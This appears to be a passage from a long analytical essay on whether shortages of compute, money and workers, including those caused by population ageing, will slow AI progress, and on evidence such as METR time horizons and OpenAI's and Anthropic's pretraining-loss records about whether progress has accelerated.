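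In this example, correcting the error lowers the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about a quarter, which would raise Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 15% to 20%. But Davidson made up all the numbers, and his view that the correction is small depends on a guess that companies measure progress every few months. Over several years, as compute grows a thousandfold, the error could be much larger. He asks companies to publish the comparison, which they could make fairly easily.

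Researchers may also have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and if it stopped, they could look for methods that suit smaller runs. Even if they found none, a slowdown would delay the benefits of large-scale algorithms rather than remove them. A method that needs ten times today's compute would become useful in 1.7 years if compute grew fourfold a year, and in 3.3 years if it grew twofold.

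### A million researchers at once

Adding automated researchers may help less than making existing ones faster. The economist Phil Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two identical factories produce twice as many cars as one, but two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would. Progress therefore depends on how well researchers can divide a problem, coordinate and combine the results.

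Jones's equation accounts for some duplicated work through λ, but it lets progress speed up without limit as the number of researchers rises. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. If better technology raises this ceiling as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still apply. If the ceiling rises somewhat more slowly, progress can still explode, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

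Cotra's estimate avoids part of this problem. She compares the effect of AI to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which, unlike employing ten times as many researchers, requires no extra coordination. Further gains may depend more on running many copies of a model, and METR experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt how much that would help. AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a higher but steadier cost. However, a small project like this may have fewer improvements to find than a leading company's whole research programme.

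### Improvement after pretraining

Companies can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from this later training. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, and OpenAI has proposed capping it to slow AI development. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used each model's release date and its perplexity after pretraining to predict its ECI score.

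Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 ECI points per year of release date. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so models whose pretraining did not improve would have progressed 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov found similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This is good evidence that progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving, but Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. Some developers of open models may also have trained them on the answers of stronger closed models, so part of the gain may have depended on other companies' compute.

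Later training and reasoning both use chips, so the 52% is also not an estimate of progress without more of them. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between longer training, more experiments and letting its models think longer for customers, so it probably couldn't keep up even half of the old pace through later training alone.

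## Whether ageing slows or speeds AI in the next two decades

A country can run short of workers long before its population shrinks much, because a large generation retires while smaller ones start work. In the United States, the last baby boomers turn 65 in 2029. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the working-age population is already falling. Jones's and Hanson's arguments mostly concern the second half of the century, but ageing could affect AI within the period most forecasts cover. It could slow AI by leaving AI companies, chip factories and building sites short of staff, or by reducing the money available for research. It could also speed AI up, since employers who cannot find workers have more reason to buy machines.

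### Fewer AI researchers

The most direct effect would be on the number of people doing AI research. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour gives a rough idea of its size. Over the long run, the model implies

growth of effective compute = growth of C + (λ ÷ β) × ((1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L)

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is labour's weight. The growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth counts as 1.386. Suppose λ ÷ β is 1, α is 0.5 and both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year. The table shows how changes in research labour would affect the timing of a milestone that would be ten years away with constant labour.

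| Research labour each year | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 20% | 8.8-fold | 9 years 7 months |
| Stays constant | 8.0-fold | 10 years |
| Shrinks 1% | 7.96-fold | 10 years 9 days |
| Shrinks 3% | 7.9-fold | 10 years 4 weeks |

If labour shrinks by 1% a year instead of staying constant, the growth rate falls by about a quarter of one per cent. If labour had been growing 20% a year and stopped, the growth rate would fall by about 4%, a delay of five months. With a labour weight of 0.67, the estimate for OpenAI, a 1% yearly decline still lowers the growth rate by only about 0.4%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of ageing, since AI companies can keep hiring from other fields.

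However, the calculation takes compute growth as given, although that growth depends on people to build factories and data centres. If a shortage of builders or chip engineers cut compute growth from fourfold to threefold a year, effective compute would grow 21% more slowly and the milestone would come more than two and a half years later. That is over 80 times the effect of losing 1% of researchers a year.

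### Engineers and electricians

Taiwan is the clearest case, since it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The head of TSMC said in June that the company's greatest shortage was talent, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). He also called for more training, and TSMC intends to keep most of its production and research in Taiwan, according to a Business Times report with the same title (2026). Moving elsewhere would be hard in any case. *TSIA 30* (Yu, 2026) describes a dense network of specialised manufacturers that Taiwan built up over decades and that competitors struggle to copy.

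Demographic figures support the chief executive's complaint about talent, although he has a reason to make it because he wants more public money for training. Taipei Times' *Notes from Central Taiwan* (2026) reports an official projection that the number of 18-year-olds in Taiwan will fall below 200,000 for the first time. The later decline is largely settled, because only about 135,000 babies were born there in 2024.

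If TSMC's roughly 100,000 employees each stay for 40 years and the company grows by 5% a year, it needs about 7,500 recruits a year, nearly 4% of a year group of 200,000. If it kept growing at that pace until 2042, when the babies of 2024 turn 18, it would need over 16,000, or 12% of that year's 18-year-olds. TSMC can recruit abroad and automate more of its work, so it may still find enough workers. But these figures suggest that the shortage will be much more serious in the late 2030s than it is now, and many forecasters expect AI to be doing most research before then.

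South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, faces a similar decline. Official projections from 2023 show its working-age population falling from 36.7 million in 2022 to about 33.4 million in 2032, close to 1% a year. Japan's chip suppliers have kept their position in the industry while the country's working-age population fell from about 87 million in 1995 to 74 million in 2023, though for most of that time they did not have to expand nearly as fast as they do now.

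In the United States the more immediate concern is construction. The country had about 820,000 electricians in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 9% more by 2034, with around 80,000 vacancies a year. Only about 7,000 of those come from growth and the rest from people retiring or moving to other work, so most new electricians will be replacing people who leave.

SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centre capacity to be finished in 2027. If each gigawatt takes 1,500 electricians two years to wire, which is only a plausible guess, the work would occupy 57,000 electricians for two years, or about one in 14. Such a surge would probably strain the trade more than retirements, which change slowly and which employers can predict.

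AI companies can outbid most other customers for these workers. On the same guess, a 100-megawatt data centre needs 300 years of electricians' labour. Doubling their pay from $150,000 a year each would add $45 million, while opening a year late would cost more than $500 million by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate. Much of any shortage would therefore fall on housing and ordinary factories.

High pay helps less when almost nobody has the necessary skill. In 2023 TSMC announced that its first factory in Arizona would start production in 2025 instead of 2024, because it could not find enough people able to install the specialised equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and the factory began volume production at the end of 2024, so the shortage delayed it by months at most.

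The labour equation leaves out problems like this because it lets more of one input make up for less of another. A data centre without wiring can't run, however many chips its owner has bought. If a full crew of electricians needs the last eight months of a project, a crew a fifth smaller needs ten, and the site opens two months late. But if every site opened two months late, compute would still grow as fast as before. A shortage in one trade slows growth year after year only if it keeps getting worse. That seems more likely for Taiwanese engineers in the 2030s than for American electricians, whom employers can train in four or five years.

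### Older researchers

Ageing might also change what researchers discover, which is one of Kenny's reasons for expecting slower progress. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes the largest recent study of the question, published in *Science* in May. Haochuan Cui and three colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. They measured each scientist's academic age (years since first publication) and two kinds of originality. Novelty, which means combining ideas that nobody had connected before, rose with academic age, while disruption, which means replacing old ideas with new ones, fell.

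Scientists also became attached to papers from around the start of their careers. The average age of the papers they cited rose by about a month for each year of their careers. The paper a scientist cited most often had typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. Senior scientists passed the habit on by steering younger colleagues towards older work, both as laboratory heads and as reviewers.

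The result depends on whether citations can measure disruption. For any paper, the index counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only its references (k):

disruption = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

A high score on the disruption index is supposed to show that a paper has made its predecessors unnecessary. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that citations from three later papers are enough for a positive score. If two cite only the new paper and one also cites its predecessors, the score is 0.33, although those citations wouldn't make the paper revolutionary.

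In the study's own data on countries, Iraq ranked first, with positive disruption scores for 57.5% of its papers, and Nigeria second, with 56%. China ranked 66th, with 26.9%, although its scientists had almost the same average academic age as those in Iraq and Nigeria. The ten highest-scoring countries had an average of about 2,600 authors, compared with 40,000 for the ten lowest. The index probably reflects local citation habits as well as originality, so the claim that young workforces make China and India more disruptive than the United States is unreliable.

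Cui and colleagues' evidence on retirement is thin too. They compared US and British papers before and after 1994, when US universities could no longer force professors to retire. The references in US papers became older relative to those in British papers, but the difference was about three months and was statistically significant in only two years.

These objections weaken the comparison of countries more than the pattern within careers, since a scientist usually stays in one field and one citation culture. The decline within careers varies a lot between people. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) compared generalists, who keep moving into new fields, with specialists. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, both groups became less disruptive with age, but generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper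 as specialists at the start of theirs. Generalists have become rarer, however, and they publish less. The paper is not independent support for the *Science* study, because two of the researchers worked on both and both use the same index.

An ageing scientific workforce would probably have little effect on AI progress. If the average age of academics rose by five years over two decades, researchers would cite work about five months older. AI research is also a young field that attracts young people, and a growing share of the work no longer depends on researchers' age. Ageing would matter more if transformative AI needed a conceptual break with current methods, because disruptive work in particular seems to decline with age.

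### Fewer start-ups

Fewer young workers also means fewer new companies. In *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit*, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024) found that slower growth in the US labour supply since the late 1970s explains roughly half of the fall in the start-up rate. They compared states whose labour supply grew at different speeds, and checked the pattern against the 1960s and 1970s, when the labour force was growing faster and the start-up rate rose.

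AI progress at the frontier depends little on the number of new companies, because a few very well-funded ones do most of the frontier research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded after the start-up rate had been falling for decades. A shortage of new firms is more likely to slow the spread of AI through the economy, since start-ups can organise their work around it from the beginning. The shortage would therefore delay economic change in the 2030s more than it would delay the technology itself.

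### A smaller economy

Ageing could also reduce the wealth that pays for AI. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) estimated how much ageing slows growth by comparing US states between 1980 and 2010. Young people leave states with weak economies, so poor growth can also cause ageing. To avoid confusing the two effects, they used only the ageing that could have been predicted by applying national survival rates to each state's age structure from at least ten years earlier.

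Maestas and colleagues found that when a state's share of adults over 60 rose by 10%, for example from 24% to 26.4%, its GDP per person fell by 5.5% relative to other states (95% confidence interval about 2% to 9%). A third of the loss came from having fewer people in work, and two thirds came from lower output per hour. Wages fell for workers in their forties and fifties as well as for older ones. The researchers suggest that younger workers may lose the help of experienced colleagues who retire, or that ageing places may start fewer businesses and adopt less new technology.

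Maestas and colleagues calculate that ageing took 0.3 percentage points a year off growth in GDP per person from 1980 to 2010 and 1.2 points from 2010 to 2020, and that it will take off 0.6 points a year in the 2020s. The 1.2-point figure is hard to believe. GDP per person grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, so without ageing it would have grown 2.7%, far above the 1.88% average of the previous three decades. They also warn that comparing states leaves out national responses, such as a higher retirement age, which could soften the effect, or higher taxes, which could worsen it.

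Even if the loss of 0.6 percentage points of annual growth continued for another ten years, it would hardly affect AI investment. The economy would end up about 6% smaller. If AI investment were also 6% smaller but growing 70% a year, it would reach any given level six weeks late. At 20% growth, the delay would be four months.

### Pensions and savings

Pensions and health care for the old will take a growing share of public money. The trust fund that helps pay US old-age pensions is due to run out in the early 2030s, after which its income would cover only about three quarters of promised benefits. Congress will then have to find more money, and it might cut funding for university research and subsidies for chip factories.

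Public money now pays for only a small part of AI development. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main US subsidy for chipmaking, provided about $53 billion over several years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest more than that every month. Cuts to public funding could do more harm to the training of future researchers, but most of that harm would appear only in the 2030s and 2040s. Governments might also tax AI companies to pay for pensions, which would more directly reduce the money available for chips.

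Ageing could raise or lower private savings. People save most in the years before they retire, which makes borrowing cheaper, and later spend what they saved, which makes it more expensive. A shrinking workforce needs fewer offices and machines, which reduces demand for loans, while AI increases it. For this reason, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an economic model of the United States, includes ageing and AI as simultaneous influences on the return to capital. The paper puts US private investment in AI at about $286 billion in 2025.

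Interest rates matter less for chips than for most investments because chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly. A rise in the interest rate from 6% to 7% adds less than 3% to the yearly payments on a five-year loan, but 11% to those on a 30-year loan for a power station. If an ageing population saved less and so pushed up interest rates, electricity for AI would therefore become noticeably more expensive in the 2030s, but the price of computing itself would change little.

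### Robots in ageing countries

A shortage of workers also gives employers a reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this using data on the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, using projections up to 2025. Like Maestas and colleagues, they used only the part of ageing that past birth rates could predict, to check whether ageing was the cause.

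For each 10-percentage-point rise in that ratio, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, while the average increase across countries was 3. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1, Japan 13.8 and the United States 8.4. The gap between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had had Germany's demographic trends.

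Ageing countries also developed more of the technology. A 20-point rise in the ratio, about the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with twice the robot exports relative to other exports of industrial goods and a 24% higher share of patents related to robotics. These inventions spread to other countries, with Germany and Japan making over 80% of the 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for ageing, population growth or decline no longer predicted how many robots a country adopted.

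It is less clear that automation makes up for the lost output, and ageing can encourage companies to buy robots and still leave the economy somewhat poorer. Across 24 countries, a 10-point rise in the ratio was associated with a 1.9% fall in output per worker, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 6%. Maestas and colleagues estimate a fall of 8% in output per hour on roughly the same scale. That is within the interval, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

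The result is harder to apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between ageing and computer imports, and either no link or a negative one with computer patents. They attribute this to robots replacing middle-aged people in manual jobs, which older workers find hard to do. Today's AI mostly does office work, where older employees remain productive for longer. An ageing country may therefore be short of welders but still have plenty of accountants, which would give its companies less reason to automate accounting.

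Early evidence on AI adoption fits that doubt. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* reports that most Americans were using generative AI within three years of its release, a faster uptake than for personal computers or the internet, although the United States is much younger than Japan or Germany. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people of working age used Claude most intensively in Israel, which has the highest birth rate of any rich country, but South Korea, with one of the lowest, was also near the top. One company's customers are a poor sample of AI use, but income seems to have mattered more than age. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* finds that low birth rates encourage labour-saving technology, but its data cover 1970 to 2020, almost entirely before generative AI.

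Labour shortages could matter more once AI can control capable robots. Employers in care, farming and construction in ageing countries will then want machines for jobs they cannot fill, and manufacturers in Japan, Germany and South Korea already know how to make them. This could shorten the time between the automation of AI research and an economic transformation, which needs physical work as well as software. It would not help anyone automate AI research sooner.

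## Whether AI progress has slowed so far

If shortages of compute, money or people were already holding AI back, progress should have slowed by now. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, many people thought it had.

### The plateau reports

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, yet smaller reasoning models beat it on mathematics and coding. OpenAI withdrew it from developers within five months. GPT-5 followed in August to a lukewarm reception, because many users had expected a leap like the one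 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Most of this evidence consisted of anonymous accounts and impressions of new products. The companies kept the most relevant measurements to themselves. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 largely by its pretraining loss on in-house code excluded from training. OpenAI published those figures only in November 2026, when its chief scientist included them in a proposal for shared limits on AI development (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

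The figures suggest that the plateau reports were about half right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out the following year. The larger training run had worked, but the resulting model was too expensive for most uses. In 2025 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka rejected the claim that pretraining had plateaued, and he takes the new figures as confirmation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026). They do confirm his view for 2026, but OpenAI's ordinary models from 2023 to 2025 fit the plateau reports quite well.

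AI as a whole had not stalled when GPT-5 was released, although the model disappointed many users. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4. That is nearly five doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months, slightly faster than the trend METR had published that spring.

### Time horizons

METR calculates time horizons from a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes at a 50% success rate, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, not that it works for that long itself.

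The original analysis found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models since 2024, the doubling time is closer to four months. Starting from Opus 4.5, a four-month doubling time would mean that models reach tasks that take a person a working month by August 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, they would reach them by November 2028.

Progress at this rate also makes the existing test tasks too short. If time horizons double every four months, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes grows to almost 39 hours in a year, longer than nearly all the tasks in the original set. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),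 the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts, or from a guess where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the date of a milestone by about five months at four months per doubling. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take most professionals, and the doubling time could change.

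Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

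This makes the recent acceleration more impressive. Leading models took from early 2023 to late 2024 to go from about five minutes to half an hour, which was the easy stretch. They then went from half an hour to nearly five hours in only about 13 months.

### Epoch AI's test

Growth in time horizons might have sped up because of something peculiar to METR's tasks, so in April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. These were the time horizon, the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI took the data available up to a given date and fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at some future date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added the next result and repeated the test.

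All the measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several curves that steepen continuously also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. But the success of the two lines suggests that the pace changed once, when reasoning models arrived. If AI had been steadily speeding up its own development, the line for reasoning models should have bent upwards.

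WeirdML is an important exception. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained their models for. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so it is easy to train models for them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

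### Two companies, two dates

After METR's November report on Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and took the lead, so the industry's trend followed theirs. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The two episodes were therefore one acceleration at each company rather than two successive doublings of the industry's pace.

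The public record for Anthropic can be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. If so, some of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain, but most of it remains.

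Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models with the benchmarks in mind. dprkay suggests that this might make progress on the index look closer to a straight line than it really is, and warns that the error bars are large enough that the change of slope could be noise.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss avoids benchmarks altogether. A company calculates it from the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like" and the score depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Averaging over the whole text gives

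loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its held-out code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open problems in mathematics. This means that the typical probability they assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

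Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss. Other ways of fitting the lines give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish report on METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one.

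This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, progress on loss should slow. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the remaining loss above some minimum, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

However, loss seems to have dropped early, stayed almost flat for two or three years and then dropped again, so two straight lines are not the best description of the record. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a loss of about 0.904, so most of the fall before 2026 had already happened by then. Over the whole period, loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, or nearly 0.06 a year, which is almost three times the "slow" rate and well under half the "fast" one.

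OpenAI's test could mislead in other ways. It consists entirely of code, so a company could lower a model's loss on it by putting more code in the training data, without making the model better at anything else. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the change would hide some of the improvement during the flat period, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

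### Anthropic's loss and the missing jump

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its co-founder and chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of this difference to the preceding years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

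The levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because each company tests on its own code and, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic divides text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company cuts the file into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67.

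Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's in-house capability index and o3 scores 149. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025, so at that pace the 22-point difference would represent almost a year and a half of progress. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says hardly changes loss.

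In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a new acceleration at that point. In a research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A benchmark lets a model write out many steps before it answers, whereas pretraining loss measures its predictions one token at a time. OpenAI's gains could have come mostly from better use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026, with little change in the combined pace. This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports. Even if it is wrong, a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls clearly does not mean that AI progress is seven times faster.

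### Why the pace changed

Any explanation has to account for changes at quite different times:

| Measure | Change of pace | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling time fell from about 7 months to about 4 | Around 2024 |
| ECI of OpenAI's models | About twice as fast | Mid-to-late 2024 |
| ECI of Anthropic's models | About twice as fast | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 4 to 10 times as fast | Early 2026 |
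| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Faster, but less clearly | 2026 |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | – |

AI doing more of the research cannot explain why progress sped up in 2024, when coding agents were still poor. It could explain much of the later speed-up at Anthropic, and METR thinks it does. If so, there is no reason to expect a return to the old pace. Progress should speed up further as models improve, until a shortage of compute or some other bottleneck prevents it.

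The public evidence is less decisive. METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest cause of the acceleration, and the other called it one of the two biggest. dprkay also notes that another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Davidson observes that anyone who doubts AI's contribution has to believe either that other inputs sped up or that research effort now produces more progress than before.

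nostalgebraist proposes the simpler explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning doubled each company's pace of progress when it arrived, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. This explanation fits the ECI dates better than any other. If it is right, reinforcement learning will not double Anthropic's pace again.

The gains should eventually slow, because reinforcement learning compute can grow faster than total training compute only while its share of the total is rising. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 5% to 50% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold that year. The next year it can grow at most eightfold, even if its share reaches 100%, and after that at most fourfold a year. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may already be too high to double again.

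AI progress has not slowed yet. OpenAI's models kept improving at their faster pace long after 2024, perhaps because better pretraining took over from reinforcement learning as the source of the gains. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain this, because it barely affects loss.

**A one-time catch-up.** In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Loss began falling faster at almost exactly that time. Once OpenAI had fixed its training problems, it could apply two years of improvements at once and use the computing capacity that had built up.

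Ordinary work on data can add up to a large improvement over several years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, which is nearly a doubling each year. Patel and Han tested only runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on fairly easy benchmarks, so the figures may not apply to the largest models.

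The catch-up explanation most clearly predicts a return to slower progress, at least in pretraining. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog, its loss should fall at roughly the long-run average of 0.06 a year, or more slowly if the scaling laws hold. Catch-up seems to me the best explanation for OpenAI's loss record, but it does not explain why Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling, may have sped up too. If OpenAI's loss is still falling by 0.15 a year in late 2027, a backlog will no longer plausibly explain it.

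**More compute.** A larger training run gives a jump in capability, but progress then returns to its old rate if compute grows only as fast as before. Mythos may partly reflect such a jump. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and the world's computing capacity was growing no faster in 2026 than before. Extra compute more plausibly contributed to OpenAI's catch-up, because the company had capacity that it had previously used on failed training runs. If compute explained most of the recent progress, that progress would slow when compute growth slows.

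These explanations are compatible, and the dates suggest that more than one is right. Even a full return to slower growth would not erase the gains from the faster period. If the doubling time were four months for two years, there would be six doublings, which would have taken three and a half years at the original rate of one every seven months. If the doubling time then went back to seven months, models would stay 18 months ahead of the old trend.

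### Weaker on judgement

All this evidence is strongest for tasks that a computer can check. METR's November update included work that needs more judgement, and models did much worse on it. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning helps to explain the difference. It needs a clear signal of success, which programs and proofs provide because they can be checked at once. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice, so a model gets very little practice at choosing one. The speed-up in programming and mathematics is therefore a poor guide to progress on work without quick and reliable tests.

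### The cost of each task

Some of the progress may also be too expensive to use. Toby Ord has argued that the cost of AI's best results is rising exponentially, with some models now costing nearly as much per hour as a person. If companies have reached longer time horizons mainly by spending more on each attempt, progress will slow when customers refuse to pay. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees.

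A rising bill does not settle this, because longer tasks cost more when people do them too. The useful comparison is

relative cost = cost of the model's attempt ÷ (hours a person needs × hourly wage)

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the cost of attempting a task at the horizon also rises eightfold, AI's cost relative to people's stays the same. If the cost of an attempt rises 20-fold, the relative cost rises 2.5-fold. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about 3% as much as an expert's, so the relative cost could rise a long way before people became cheaper for that kind of work. The price of a given level of performance also keeps falling, so a task that is barely affordable at first may soon be cheap.

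Spending inside AI companies is rising faster. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of token use were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. That is $1.9 million per researcher over a year of 250 working days. dprkay guesses that the real cost to OpenAI may be only a tenth of this, but three more doublings would raise that cost to about $1.5 million a year. A company might be willing to pay that much for its best researchers, but it could not keep doubling the amount every few weeks. Use of AI in research would then grow only as fast as new chips and lower prices allowed.

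## How far the arguments should move a forecast

Shortages of chips, money and power would mostly take effect after 2028, so steady progress up to 2026 is weak evidence against them. But many forecasters have already allowed for slower growth in computing, and pushing their forecasts back again for the same reason would count the delay twice.

### Slowdowns in older models

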